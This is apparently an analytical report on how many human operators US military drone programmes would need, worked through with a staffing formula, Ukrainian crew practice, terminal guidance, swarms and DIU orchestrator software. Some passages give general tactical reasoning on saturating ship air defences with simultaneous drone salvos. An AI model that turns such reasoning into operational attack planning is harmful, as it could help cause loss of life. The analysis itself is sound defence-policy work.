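|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 | 2027 | $5,000, falling to about $3,000 | Small one-way attack drones | 13,440 by 25 August 2026 | A drone for every squad; no number of operators |
| Army announcement of December 2025 | About 340,000 | Two years | About $3,000, by division | Small drones for combat units | Probably the same drones as above | None |
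| Hegseth's 2025 order to the Army | None; every division | End of 2026 | None | Unmanned systems in general | No total | None in the order; Telle's 2026 memo extends drone jobs, without a number |
| Massed Modular Aircraft | At least 180 | 20 by fiscal 2031, now sooner | About $10 million, without sensors or weapons | Long-range reusable aircraft | None | None |
| Hegseth's October 2026 forecast | "Millions" | None | None | One-way attack drones | Not applicable | None |

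None of these plans specifies the number of operators or the number of vehicles per operator, but two indicate who the operators might be. Telle's memo suggests specialists, whom the Army would have to recruit or retrain. Under Drone Dominance, the operators might be ordinary infantry, because the Pentagon wants every squad to have an attack drone, according to Breaking Defense.

If drones go to squads, many existing soldiers would each fly one at a time, so the Army could absorb a very large stock without raising the number of vehicles per operator. But each squad would have fewer soldiers free for other work. An American infantry squad has nine soldiers. By CSIS's figure of three to six people per drone, flying just one could occupy between a third and two-thirds of the squad, unless other units do part of the work.

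## How many operators would these quantities need?

In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service asked how many people thousands of uncrewed systems would need, but did not estimate the number. It noted that some observers wanted the services to create specialised drone branches. In late 2024, Campbell and McCubrey had called staffing an area of "significant hand waving" in *The Department of Defense's Roadmap to Mass Autonomy*. They complained that planners simply assumed that autonomy would reduce the number of people needed and that software for commanding whole fleets would arrive in time. Campbell's company builds autonomous vehicles for watching the sea, so he has no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do.

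A rough estimate needs four numbers, and officials usually announce only one of them, the size of the stock.

### From a stock of drones to a number of people

Call the stock *S*. Only a share of it, *u*, is in use at once, so at any moment *S* × *u* vehicles need somebody's attention. If each person can handle *v* vehicles, the military needs (*S* × *u*) / *v* people on duty. When the work goes on round the clock, several crews have to take turns at each control position. Call the number of crews *c*. Then:

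operators needed = (*S* × *u* × *c*) / *v*

Here *v* is vehicles per operator. For a vehicle with a crew of two it is one half, which doubles the number of people.

These estimates assume a stock of 5,000 drones, one plausible meaning of "multiple thousands", and, for now, one vehicle per operator. An army that has 2% of its drones in the air at a time, during a single daily shift, needs 100 operators. If it keeps 20% on patrol day and night with three crews per position, it needs 3,000. If it launches all 5,000 in a single salvo, it needs 5,000.

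Now suppose the army has only 300 operators:

| Use of 5,000 vehicles | In use at once | Crews per position | Operators needed at one vehicle each | Vehicles per operator if there are only 300 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickle | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Patrol | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Salvo | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | About 17 |

In the patrol case, the 300 operators work in three shifts of 100, and each shift is responsible for 1,000 vehicles, or ten per operator. In the trickle case, 200 of the 300 operators have nothing to fly. The number of operators needed varies fiftyfold across the cases, although the stock of vehicles is the same.

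Keeping a patrol of 1,000 drones in the air only makes sense if they can fly for many hours or be reused. A small one-way attack drone flies for perhaps half an hour, so an army would use up 2,000 an hour and exhaust its stock of 5,000 in two and a half hours, long before the second shift started.

The same check applies to the larger purchases. At 200,000 drones, the Pentagon's goal for small attack drones, every operator figure in the table is 40 times larger, and the patrol would need 120,000 people. But keeping 20% of that stock in the air would mean flying 40,000 short-range drones at once, and the stock would again run out in two and a half hours. Multiplying the total purchase by a crew size therefore gives a staffing figure for operations that nobody could sustain.

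### Sixty thousand drones, flown one at a time

Large quantities of drones do not necessarily require more vehicles per operator, because an army can use its drones in sequence. Suppose it has 1,000 crews of two, with one member flying while the other prepares the next drone. If each crew launches five one-way drones a day, one after another, the army uses 5,000 a day and 60,000 in twelve days, and nobody handles more than one drone at a time. Counting both crew members as operators, the army has half a vehicle per operator.

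Very few of those drones are in the air at the same time. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number in flight as the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. Five thousand launches a day is about 208 an hour. If each flight takes half an hour, an average of 104 drones are in the air, or less than 0.2% of the original 60,000. Even if all 1,000 crews flew at once, the share would be under 2%.

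When crews use expendable drones at a steady pace, buying more drones lengthens the campaign. The army could double its stock to 120,000 without adding a crew or changing how anyone works, and the drones would last 24 days instead of 12. At the same pace, 200,000 would last 40 days.

This example refutes the strongest form of the claim, that an army cannot meet a large quantity target without giving each operator more vehicles. The number of vehicles per operator has to rise when many vehicles are used at once, and the size of the stock matters only because it limits how many can be used at once. The example assumes, however, that the enemy presents targets steadily over twelve days and that an attack by a single drone is worth making. Commanders preparing for a war over Taiwan have reasons to doubt both assumptions.

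### Why a commander would want many in the air together

Air defences can engage a limited number of targets at a time. Suppose a ship can shoot down one drone every ten seconds, and an approaching drone spends a minute within range before it hits. If 60 drones arrive a minute apart, the ship destroys them all. If all 60 arrive at once, it destroys six and 54 get through.

With one drone per pilot, the second attack takes sixty pilots. A commander with only ten could give each of them six drones, or send six waves of ten drones. The ship would shoot down six drones in each wave and four would get through, or 24 in all. The commander could therefore still attack with one drone per pilot, but would get less than half the hits of sixty drones arriving together, assuming the ship never runs out of ammunition and the early hits do not weaken its defences. If the ship could shoot down ten drones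 a minute, none would get through in waves of ten, and the commander would have to find more pilots or give each of them more drones.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Replicator's first phase was meant to spread combat power over many cheap vehicles, make American forces harder to target, and get the enemy to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones. The last aim does not require many drones to arrive at once, because an interceptor costs the same whether the drone it destroys came alone or with fifty others. Spreading out combat power does require many vehicles to be present at once, though some can sit on a beach or drift at sea unattended.

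A short window for attack has a similar effect to a strong defence. If an invasion fleet comes within reach for only an hour, the 1,000 crews of the earlier example can each fly two half-hour missions, using 2,000 drones in total, assuming they need no time to reset between missions. To use 5,000 in that hour, each pilot would have to fly an average of two and a half at once. The same crews could use 5,000 in an ordinary day while flying one at a time.

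However, a salvo does not always need a pilot for each drone. Drones that fly themselves to fixed coordinates, such as the Shahed, need no operator after launch. They work against a runway or a fuel depot, but much less well against a moving ship. The *u* in the formula should count only the vehicles that need an operator while under way.

### Long flights and the Reaper's twenty people

Longer flights increase the number of drones in use at once, even when drones aren't launched in salvos, because a twenty-hour flight occupies its operators forty times as long as a half-hour one.

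The MQ-9 Reaper has the best-documented crew of any American uncrewed vehicle. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a remote crew of two, or half a vehicle per operator. The pilot also commands the mission, and the second person operates the sensors and guides the weapons. A separate station near the runway handles takeoff and landing, while a crew in the United States controls the rest of the flight by satellite.

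A Reaper has a crew of two, but one crew cannot keep it on patrol all week. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Air Force*, in November 2015 the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews, or twenty people, for each combat line, meaning one continuous patrol. It made this a formal manpower standard in March 2017.

That is much more generous than the three crews assumed for the patrol above. Three crews can cover a day in eight-hour shifts, but only if nobody ever has a day off. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes at least 4.2 crews working forty hours each. With ten, each crew flies about 17 hours a week, which leaves time for training, planning, leave and sickness. An army at war might manage with fewer crews for a while.

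Under the Air Force's standard, the patrol of 1,000 vehicles would need 10,000 operators even if each vehicle took only one person at a time. An army with 300 operators would need each of them to control about 33 vehicles at once. In planning a large fleet of long-endurance drones, *c* therefore matters at least as much as *v*.

If a third of the 180 aircraft planned to succeed the Reaper were in the air at once, with crews the size of the Reaper's, they would need 600 pilots and 600 sensor operators. The stock of 60,000 attack drones in the counterexample needed 2,000 operators, about a two-hundredth as many per drone as the Reaper's successor would need per aircraft.

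There is little public evidence on crew sizes for the smaller drones, including Replicator's, but Marine Corps training figures are a partial substitute. The Marine Corps certifies attack drone operators separately from payload specialists, who presumably prepare the explosive charges. In November 2025, the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit qualified 14 operators and 11 payload specialists, according to Nix (2025), in *Marine Corps launches new drone training program*. If all 14 operators each flew one drone at the same time, the 25 people would operate a little over half a drone per person.

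### Can the schools keep up?

The most obvious alternative to giving each operator more vehicles is to train more operators. In his speech of 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that each military department would phase in new job categories for autonomous warfare. He said the forces needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters", but Vincent does not report how many people would follow them.

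The Army had already started training drone specialists. Soldiers entering its 15X job, tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist, begin with a 15-week course at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. The school had produced 250 graduates by the end of August 2026, and Colonel Michael Gourgues, who runs it, expected 770 by the end of the year (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). Gourgues said recruiters were sending people as fast as the school could take them. At least for now, then, the supply of operators is limited more by training places than by volunteers.

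The school was graduating about thirty soldiers a week, or roughly 1,500 a year at that pace. An army that began with 300 operators would reach the 3,000 needed for the three-crew patrol in a little under two years, about the time Replicator allowed for buying the vehicles. It would have enough for the 5,000-drone salvo in just over three years. At the Air Force's ten crews per position, staffing the patrol would take about six and a half years. These estimates leave out soldiers who quit or move to other work and assume the Army never expands the school.

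Training more operators is therefore a realistic and fairly quick alternative for a stock of Replicator's size, but a less convincing one for a large fleet that patrols continuously. Graduates also have other drones to operate. The Army has not chosen one standard model, so instructors teach soldiers to fly many small, medium and large types, with an emphasis on large, long-range aircraft. This training makes graduates more useful, but it takes longer than learning to fly one simple type of attack drone.

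The Army's other new specialists are much scarcer. The first ten 390A robotics technicians graduated on 2 October 2026 after a 19-week course at Fort Bragg and will begin in special operations units (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). For their final exercise, they designed, printed and programmed a new robot under field conditions. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) lists building, repairing and programming robots among their duties, along with integrating them into combat. The technicians will advise commanders and keep other people's drones working, so counting them as ten more pilots would miss most of their value.

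On the day the robotics job was created, the Army also moved more than 600 soldiers into a new space operations job by reclassifying them from other fields. Reclassifying is far faster than recruiting, and the Army could do the same for drones wherever soldiers already fly them. But giving those soldiers a new title adds no operators, and reclassifying anyone else takes a soldier from another unit, a trade-off the Congressional Research Service raised with Congress.

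The Marine Corps relies more on people who keep their existing jobs. Its six trial courses are open to Marines of any specialty, according to Military Times. Seven regional training centres could begin teaching them immediately, and the Corps planned to equip every infantry and reconnaissance battalion to use first-person-view attack drones by May 2026. Nix links this effort directly to the Pentagon's plan to field tens of thousands of attack drones and later hundreds of thousands.

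The early numbers were much smaller. At two competitions, one near Washington and one in Okinawa, the Corps certified 19operators, five instructors, seven payload specialists and two payload specialist instructors. It expected to certify hundreds more in the following months. Instructors are likely to be the tightest constraint at the start, because an experienced pilot who teaches isn't available to fly.

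The Pentagon also seems to have trouble finding the pilots it has. In October 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit advertised for about 100 service members with first-person-view experience to fly in the next round of the Drone Dominance competition, and it wanted to build a standing registry of operators across the services (Terrill (2026), *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*). The advertisement is poor evidence of a general shortage, because the competition needs skilled pilots who can leave their units for a while. But the wish for a registry suggests that nobody had a complete list of operators.

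The Air Force's experience shows how hard it can be to staff a growing drone fleet. In August 2015 it had 908 pilots for its remotely piloted aircraft and 1,168 authorised positions, a gap of 22%. By September 2019 it had 45% more pilots, or 1,320, but authorised positions had risen to 1,652 and the gap was still 20%, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). In its 2020 review, GAO also recommended that the Air Force update the number of instructors it required.

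During that shortage, the Air Force ran with unfilled positions for years and crews had too little time away from combat duty, but it did not have to assign each pilot several Reapers. Overworking crews is another way to cope with having too few operators for the vehicles. It reduces the attention available for each engagement decision, just as extra vehicles would, but the formula reflects it only if *c* falls.

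### Leaving drones in storage, or unarmed

An army can also keep *u* low by storing most of its drones. Armies normally stockpile munitions, and they don't need a crew for each shell.

These drones can be stored for only a limited time before they become obsolete. Defense officials told the Congressional Research Service that they intended to use Replicator systems for much shorter periods than traditional equipment before replacing them with newer designs. After five years, a drone may have an obsolete radio that the enemy can easily jam. Rather than discard old drones, the services might use them up in training, which would also give operators practice. Otherwise, the services would be under pressure to use a large, ageing stock early in a war, which would increase the number of drones in the air at once.

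Drones assigned to unarmed work require no engagement decisions, so a high number of them per operator is less worrying. But they still need supervision, and the formula gives the same result for a supply truck as for a bomber if both need the same amount.

Unarmed aircraft can require more people than armed ones. *Apples and Oranges*, an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine item from the years when the Air Force still flew the MQ-1 Predator, put the staff for one continuous patrol by a Predator or Reaper at about 170. A patrol by the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance aircraft, took about 260, including some 160 analysts who studied its images. An Air Force spokesman cautioned against comparing the two directly, since they collect very different amounts of information. Still, most of the Global Hawk's staff were analysts, whose work a better autopilot would not have reduced.

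### The people whom control software does not replace

On the same figures, raising the number of vehicles per operator may save an air force few people. With ten crews of two, only about twenty of the 170 people behind a Reaper patrol would be at its main controls. If software let each crew fly two aircraft, each patrol would need ten crew members instead of twenty, and the total would fall to 160, a saving of about 6%. Removing the crews would save 12%. The calculation is rough because the ten-crew standard is probably newer than the figure of 170. It also leaves out software that recognises objects in images, which might replace some of the analysts but would be a different product from software for flying more aircraft.

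While he led the Air Force's special operations command, Lieutenant General James Slife complained that the Reaper needed too many people on the ground. AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* mentions takeoff and landing crews, long runways, and mobile air conditioning to cool the electronics. Mechanics and fuel suppliers also have to be near the aircraft, even when its pilot is in Nevada.

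Boats and undersea vehicles need similar help. In a 2018 report on the Navy and Marine Corps, GAO called the people who launch, navigate and recover uncrewed systems integral to operations. The Navy department already had at least 24 types of these systems, and GAO found that the services would have trouble determining their future requirements until they updated their personnel policies. Six years later, a new Navy squadron preparing to field hundreds of small uncrewed boats said it had no guidance and was writing the instruction manuals itself.

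Campbell and McCubrey, who cite that squadron, expect the military to rely heavily at first on manufacturers' staff, who would work alongside operators to fix faults. They also predict that keeping such fleets running will quickly cost more than buying them. This is plausible for boats that come back from each mission needing repairs, but much less so for a drone that flies once. They propose, among other remedies, paying companies to provide the hardware as a service, which would benefit firms like Campbell's. It would also remove some support staff from the military's headcount without reducing the number of people doing the work.

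One-way drones do not need to be recovered, but somebody has to unpack, assemble, charge, arm and carry each one. A photograph with Scanlon's article shows soldiers in Poland checking the centre of gravity of a Hornet attack drone they have just assembled. The Army's 15X course and the Marines' basic course both teach people to assemble and maintain drones as well as fly them, so the operator often does the support work too.

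This limits what software can achieve for small attack drones. Suppose preparing one takes an hour of a soldier's time and flying it takes half an hour. In a ten-hour day, a soldier working alone can launch six or seven. If software took over the flying completely, the soldier could prepare and launch ten. The number of drones used per soldier would grow by only half, no matter how many vehicles one operator could control.

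The labour needed to prepare drones depends on how many an army launches, whether singly or together. If each drone takes an hour to prepare, a salvo of 5,000 takes 5,000 hours of labour. Three hundred operators could supervise the whole attack if software let each of them direct 17 drones. But preparing the drones without help would first take them most of two ten-hour days.

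## How does Ukraine crew drones in such numbers?

Ukraine's armed forces use far more small attack drones than the Pentagon plans to buy, and most of their crews fly one drone at a time. Ukrainian companies made 800,000 military drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The forecast for 2026 rose from 7 million in that article to 10 million in TechRadar's later *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. The armed forces received 3 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the defence minister's total cited in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). That is fifteen times the 200,000 that the Pentagon wants by 2027.

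The latest figures on drone use cover October 2026, when the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, counted 255,605 missions. About 151,500 were strikes and 104,000 were reconnaissance, and the branch claimed to have hit 64,807 targets, according to h.ua's *Жовтень став рекордним для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026). The national total is higher because other Ukrainian units also fly drones. In November 2025, all the forces together flew more than 304,000 missions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025).

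The branch's strike missions average about 4,900 a day, almost exactly the pace in the earlier worked example, where 1,000 two-person crews had about 100 drones in the air at a time and nobody flew two at once.

The branch sets each strike crew a target of ten confirmed enemy casualties a month, which allows a rough check on the number of crews. *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, adds that crews fight on 15 to 20 days a month. The branch claimed 16,796 casualties in October. If crews met the target on average, there were about 1,700 of them, and each flew five or six strikes per combat day. Even if they averaged twice the target, and there were half as many crews, each would have flown about ten a day, which a crew can do one drone at a time.

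### Pilot, navigator and munitions handler

CSIS's figure of three to six people per first-person-view drone reflects a crew that divides up several jobs. The munitions handler attaches the explosive and arms the drone before takeoff. K-2, a Ukrainian drone unit, trains its handlers from scratch in two weeks, and they work from the same position as the pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025).

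The pilot wears video goggles and steers with a hand controller. RSI Europe, a drone maker, says the pilot doesn't have to be the most tactically experienced member of the team or keep track of the wider situation. The navigator tracks the situation, watching the same video on a separate screen and telling the pilot where to go. The Unmanned Systems Forces' recruitment notice *FPV crew navigator* also lists studying the terrain beforehand, identifying targets and recording the results among the navigator's jobs.

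At least two people usually look at a target before the drone hits it, and the one who identifies it isn't flying the drone. A single operator running several drones would lose that second check unless someone else stayed to watch.

Some units use smaller crews by merging jobs. One notice, *Navigator / UAV Loadout Specialist*, assigns one person to plan routes, guide the pilot, set up antennas and prepare the drone for flight. That person and a pilot could form a crew of two, which would raise vehicles per operator from a third to a half without new software.

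### More people, organised into more crews

Ukraine has met the demand for crews mainly by adding people. In 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces planned to grow from 2.2% of the military to 5%, enough to cover the whole front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. By June 2026 ArmyInform put the share at 3%, while Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* put it at 2.5%. The army has since begun recruiting for its second new drone brigade of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Second drone brigade in two months*.

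These percentages understate how many people the drone effort requires. They leave out the drone units within infantry brigades and other formations. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, also warns in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that each operator depends on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare.

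Even 3% of the armed forces is a lot of people for the number of drones in the air. If the armed forces have about 900,000 members, the branch has about 27,000. They flew about 8,200 missions a day in October, or roughly one for every three people.

Estimates of how many operators Ukraine trains differ widely. Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces* reports the defence ministry's figure of more than 5,000 for 2025, and Tollast takes this as a sign that the training system is small. But *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study based on interviews in Ukraine, found that three large charities alone had trained more than 250,000 people since 2022. The ministry's figure seems to cover only a newly certified network of schools, and the charities' total includes courses in engineering, navigation and defence against drones. The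 number of new pilots per year is probably well above 5,000 and well below the roughly 60,000 that the charities' total might suggest.

Russia has also added drone crews, so the two armies with the most experience of mass drone warfare have both chosen to expand this way. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone branch, estimated that Russian drone units grew from 86,000 people to 114,000 in the first four months of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*.

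### Software for the last stretch of the flight

The most widely discussed automation in Ukraine is terminal guidance, which takes over after a person has picked the target:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds the target on the camera.
2. The pilot selects the target, and a small computer on the drone locks on to it.
3. The computer finds the target again in each new camera image and steers towards it.
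4. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on, because it no longer needs commands.

Many existing systems track a target by following a patch of pixels, somewhat like a camera's autofocus. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 module instead recognises a particular vehicle and tracks its outline, so that the drone can aim for the middle. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, the company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, called this the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot.

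Terminal guidance makes the hardest part of the pilot's job easier, but the pilot still flies one drone for the rest of the journey, so the number of vehicles per operator doesn't rise. Terminal guidance can reduce the number of drones a crew has to launch. If a crew's hit rate rose from 35% to 70%, it would need 20 launches instead of 40 to hit 14 targets. In the staffing formula, fewer drones would be in use at once, but each person would still handle the same number.

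Some evidence suggests that guided drones have good hit rates. Major Maksym Gromov said his unit had launched 608 of them in five months and that 436, or about 72%, hit their targets, 284 of which were moving. He gave the figures at an event that The Fourth Law helped organise, and Resilience Media's account doesn't include a hit rate for the same unit's unguided drones. A colleague of Azhnyuk's claims that guidance makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times as effective.

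In September 2025 Azhnyuk predicted that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months (Ukrainska Pravda, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, 2025). Gromov said that putting guidance on even half of Ukraine's drones would transform the battlefield, so most presumably still lacked it.

Operators also lose some control, because the decision to engage becomes final a little earlier. Once the link is gone, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls in front of the target.

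### One pilot, five bombers

Automating the journey raises the number of vehicles per operator. Heavy bomber drones often fly 35 to 60 km to their targets, which takes more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot has little to do for most of that time. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* attributes this approach to a shortage of manpower.

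This works because the bombers don't all need the pilot at once, so the pilot can supervise all five while making one engagement decision at a time. If each strike takes four minutes, five bombers need 20 minutes of the pilot's attention and have to arrive at least four minutes apart. A commander who wanted all five to strike together to overwhelm an air defence would still need five pilots or software that did more of the attack.

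The same idea is spreading to cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plots routes that keep a group of drones from colliding. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give the number of drones per operator, and it is still working to spread the technology. Delivering cargo this way is also easier than attacking, because nobody has to decide whether to strike a target.

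Andrii Chulyk, who runs the software company Sine Engineering, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. His company's modules let a small drone fly to an observation point, watch for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the operator only turns the camera.

Some automation does not reduce the number of people needed. An officer in Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. Ground robots also still need a driver for most of a trip, because cratered dirt roads are much harder for an autopilot than open sky.

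### Swarms in combat

The best-known combat swarms use software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, and most public information about them comes from the company or from one Wall Street Journal report in 2025. The Journal described a night attack in which one drone scouted, identified a Russian position and plotted a route, and the drones that followed decided when to drop their bombs. The attack used three drones in all, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025).

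SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that an officer told the Journal his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year. Most missions used three drones, some used up to eight, and tests had reached 25.

Swarmer claims that its software cuts the people needed for such a mission from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. That is three drones per operator, but only one per crew member, up from a third. Counted by crew member, the software would have tripled the ratio, but only to that of a lone pilot flying one drone. If the same crew flew eight drones, the ratio would be almost three.

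It is less clear who chooses the target. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the operator sets a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. The operator has approved the particular target if that order comes after seeing what the scout found, but only an area if it is a standing order given before takeoff. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision, but they develop such systems, and no independent observer has published an account of how operators do this in practice.

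Swarmer's mission totals can also be misleading. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had used the software in more than 70,000 operations, and Fink and Westlake put the total at more than 100,000 a year later. That is an increase of about 2,500 missions a month, or 1% of what the drone branch alone flew in October 2026. Many of those missions may have used the software for a single drone. Tollast, who doesn't work for a maker, writes that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields.

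### Is Ukraine short of pilots or of drones?

People who favour giving each operator more drones often argue that the limit is people, not machines. Richard Drake makes this case in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a RUSI guest commentary. He notes that training an operator takes three to four weeks and that frequent changes to drones require retraining. Members of Lasar's Group told LB.ua (2026) that the group began publicising itself because it needed recruits as well as money to grow.

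Crews are also targets. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces struck nearly 10,000 Russian drone-operator positions in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month* (2026). He added that Russia had recruited only about a fifth of the contract soldiers it wanted for its drone units. Russia presumably hunts Ukrainian crews just as hard. The danger gives commanders a reason to expose fewer people, though a strike that kills a pilot who controls five bombers takes all five out of action.

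But the figures don't show that Ukraine has more drones than its pilots can fly. OSW, a Polish research centre, estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred first-person-view drones a month and needed about 2,500. The Australian Army Research Centre puts average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, and the 3 million first-person-view drones supplied that year come to 250,000 a month. If pilots had been the main limit, far more drones would have gone unused. A lack of money has also limited production. President Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could build about eight million unmanned systems a year but couldn't afford to, according to Janes.

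Experienced pilots are probably scarcer than pilots in general. Matlack and Gill heard repeatedly that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. The estimate comes from people in the business, some of whom sell drones, but it would explain how an army can train thousands of new pilots and still feel short of good ones.

### What carries over to a war in the Pacific

Ukraine's methods suit the small attack drones that the Pentagon is buying for infantry squads. According to Tollast, most Ukrainian drone engagements take place well within 10 km, so a crew can drive to a position near the front and fly from there. If Russia destroys the position, another crew can arrive by road. American soldiers on an island could fight in a similar way against ships close to shore, provided they and their drones were there before the war began. Replacing them would require a ship or aircraft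 to get past Chinese missiles.

Launching from farther away would require larger vehicles that fly for hours, so more of them would be in the air at once. Long flights also make it easier for several vehicles to share a pilot, as with the Lasar's Group bombers. If the approach takes three hours and the strike four minutes, one pilot could in principle handle dozens of vehicles, as long as they arrived one at a time and the radio or satellite link held.

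Ukraine can also draft people. Its drone units take conscripts and volunteers, and the state exempts some civilian drone instructors from mobilisation so they can keep teaching. The United States relies on volunteers, and *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) notes that recruiting and retention problems already limit the size of the US military.

An opinion article in the Washington Times (2026) warns against relying on software instead of pilots, because each layer of autonomy makes a drone more expensive to lose. Chulyk puts the price of a piloted night drone with terminal guidance at about $700, and of one that could find and destroy a target as part of a swarm at $2,000 to $3,000. For the price of one swarming drone, an army could buy three or four of the simpler kind, but it would need pilots to fly them.

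Time may matter more than price. Ukraine has had more than four years of full-scale war to build up its crews and use its drones in sequence. Bolen expects China to try to win before the United States can gather its forces, and in a war that short, thousands of drones that had to wait for a pilot would be of little use.

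## What is being built to let one person direct many vehicles?

The Pentagon rarely mentions operators when it announces how many drones it will buy, but it is much more open about staffing when it buys software. Since 2024 it has asked companies for control screens that can manage hundreds of vehicles, and for a program that would let one person command a mixed group of them by talking. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* says the motive is that American commanders can't spare the troops to operate drones one at a time, the way Ukrainian units do.

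### Replicator's software

In November 2024, a week after Hicks announced Replicator's second batch of vehicles, DIU chose seven companies to build prototype software for the programme. According to C4ISRNET (2024), the work had two parts.

The first, ORIENT, was a communications network meant to connect hundreds or even thousands of autonomous weapons over great distances at sea, according to DiNardo's *DIU seeks unmanned solutions to solve swarming network challenges at sea* (2024). The second, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), was software meant to automate the coordination of "hundreds or thousands" of vehicles, as Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reports.

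Suppose forty drones are searching a coast for landing craft. A network like ORIENT carries their messages. If drone 31 is out of range of its base, the network can pass its report through a neighbouring drone or a satellite, and reroute it if the enemy jams that path. Software like ACT divides the coast into forty strips and assigns one to each drone. If the enemy shoots down drone 31, the software gives its strip to the neighbouring drones. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), Australian, American and British soldiers tested a simple version of this in June 2026 on Salisbury Plain in England. The drones flew to an area, and swarming software divided it among them.

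DIU also wanted the coordination software to merge sightings from different sensors into a single track for each target, according to ExecutiveGov. This could save an operator a lot of work. If three drones report the same landing craft, an operator without such software has to examine three reports and may think there are three craft. With the reports merged, the operator has one engagement decision to make. Merging therefore lowers *r*, the number of targets per vehicle in the earlier formula for time per decision, which an autopilot cannot do.

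ExecutiveGov adds that DIU asked for user interfaces for managing hundreds of vehicles. This is close to an official request for more vehicles per operator, but it does not specify how many people would share the work. L3Harris (2024), one of three companies that won ACT contracts, said its prototype would operate hundreds or even thousands of vehicles simultaneously. That is the capacity of the whole system, which many operators could share.

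Breaking Defense counted 119 companies competing for the four ORIENT awards and 132 for the three ACT awards. DIU did not disclose the value of the contracts or when the work was due. Fourteen months later, DIU was again asking for software to task and coordinate mixed fleets, so the prototypes had probably not met the whole need.

### The orchestrator challenge

DIU, DAWG and the Navy launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes an orchestrator as technology that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions machines can carry out. It would sit between the person and the kind of coordinating software ACT was developing.

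Companies had twelve days to apply. Those that DIU selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days, and then faced increasingly difficult trials, or "sprints", over about six months. A company that failed a sprint was eliminated, and no company could join after the first sprint began.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample commands from DIU's guidance to companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal line with each craft behind and to the left of the one ahead. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The first command only specifies positions, but the second includes a condition that the vehicles may have to judge for themselves, hours after the operator has turned to something else.

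According to Breaking Defense, the hope is that an ordinary servicemember without special training could direct a group of vehicles. Each operator could then handle more vehicles, and many more people could be operators. If a squad leader can direct three drones by voice after an afternoon's practice, the Army doesn't need to send a specialist through a 15-week course to fly them. By increasing the number of available operators, the software could also reduce the need for each one to control many vehicles.

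### When the link fails

Under DIU's guidance, as Breaking Defense quotes it, the orchestrator must work with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run without any cloud access. Its displays must realistically show operators which links are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

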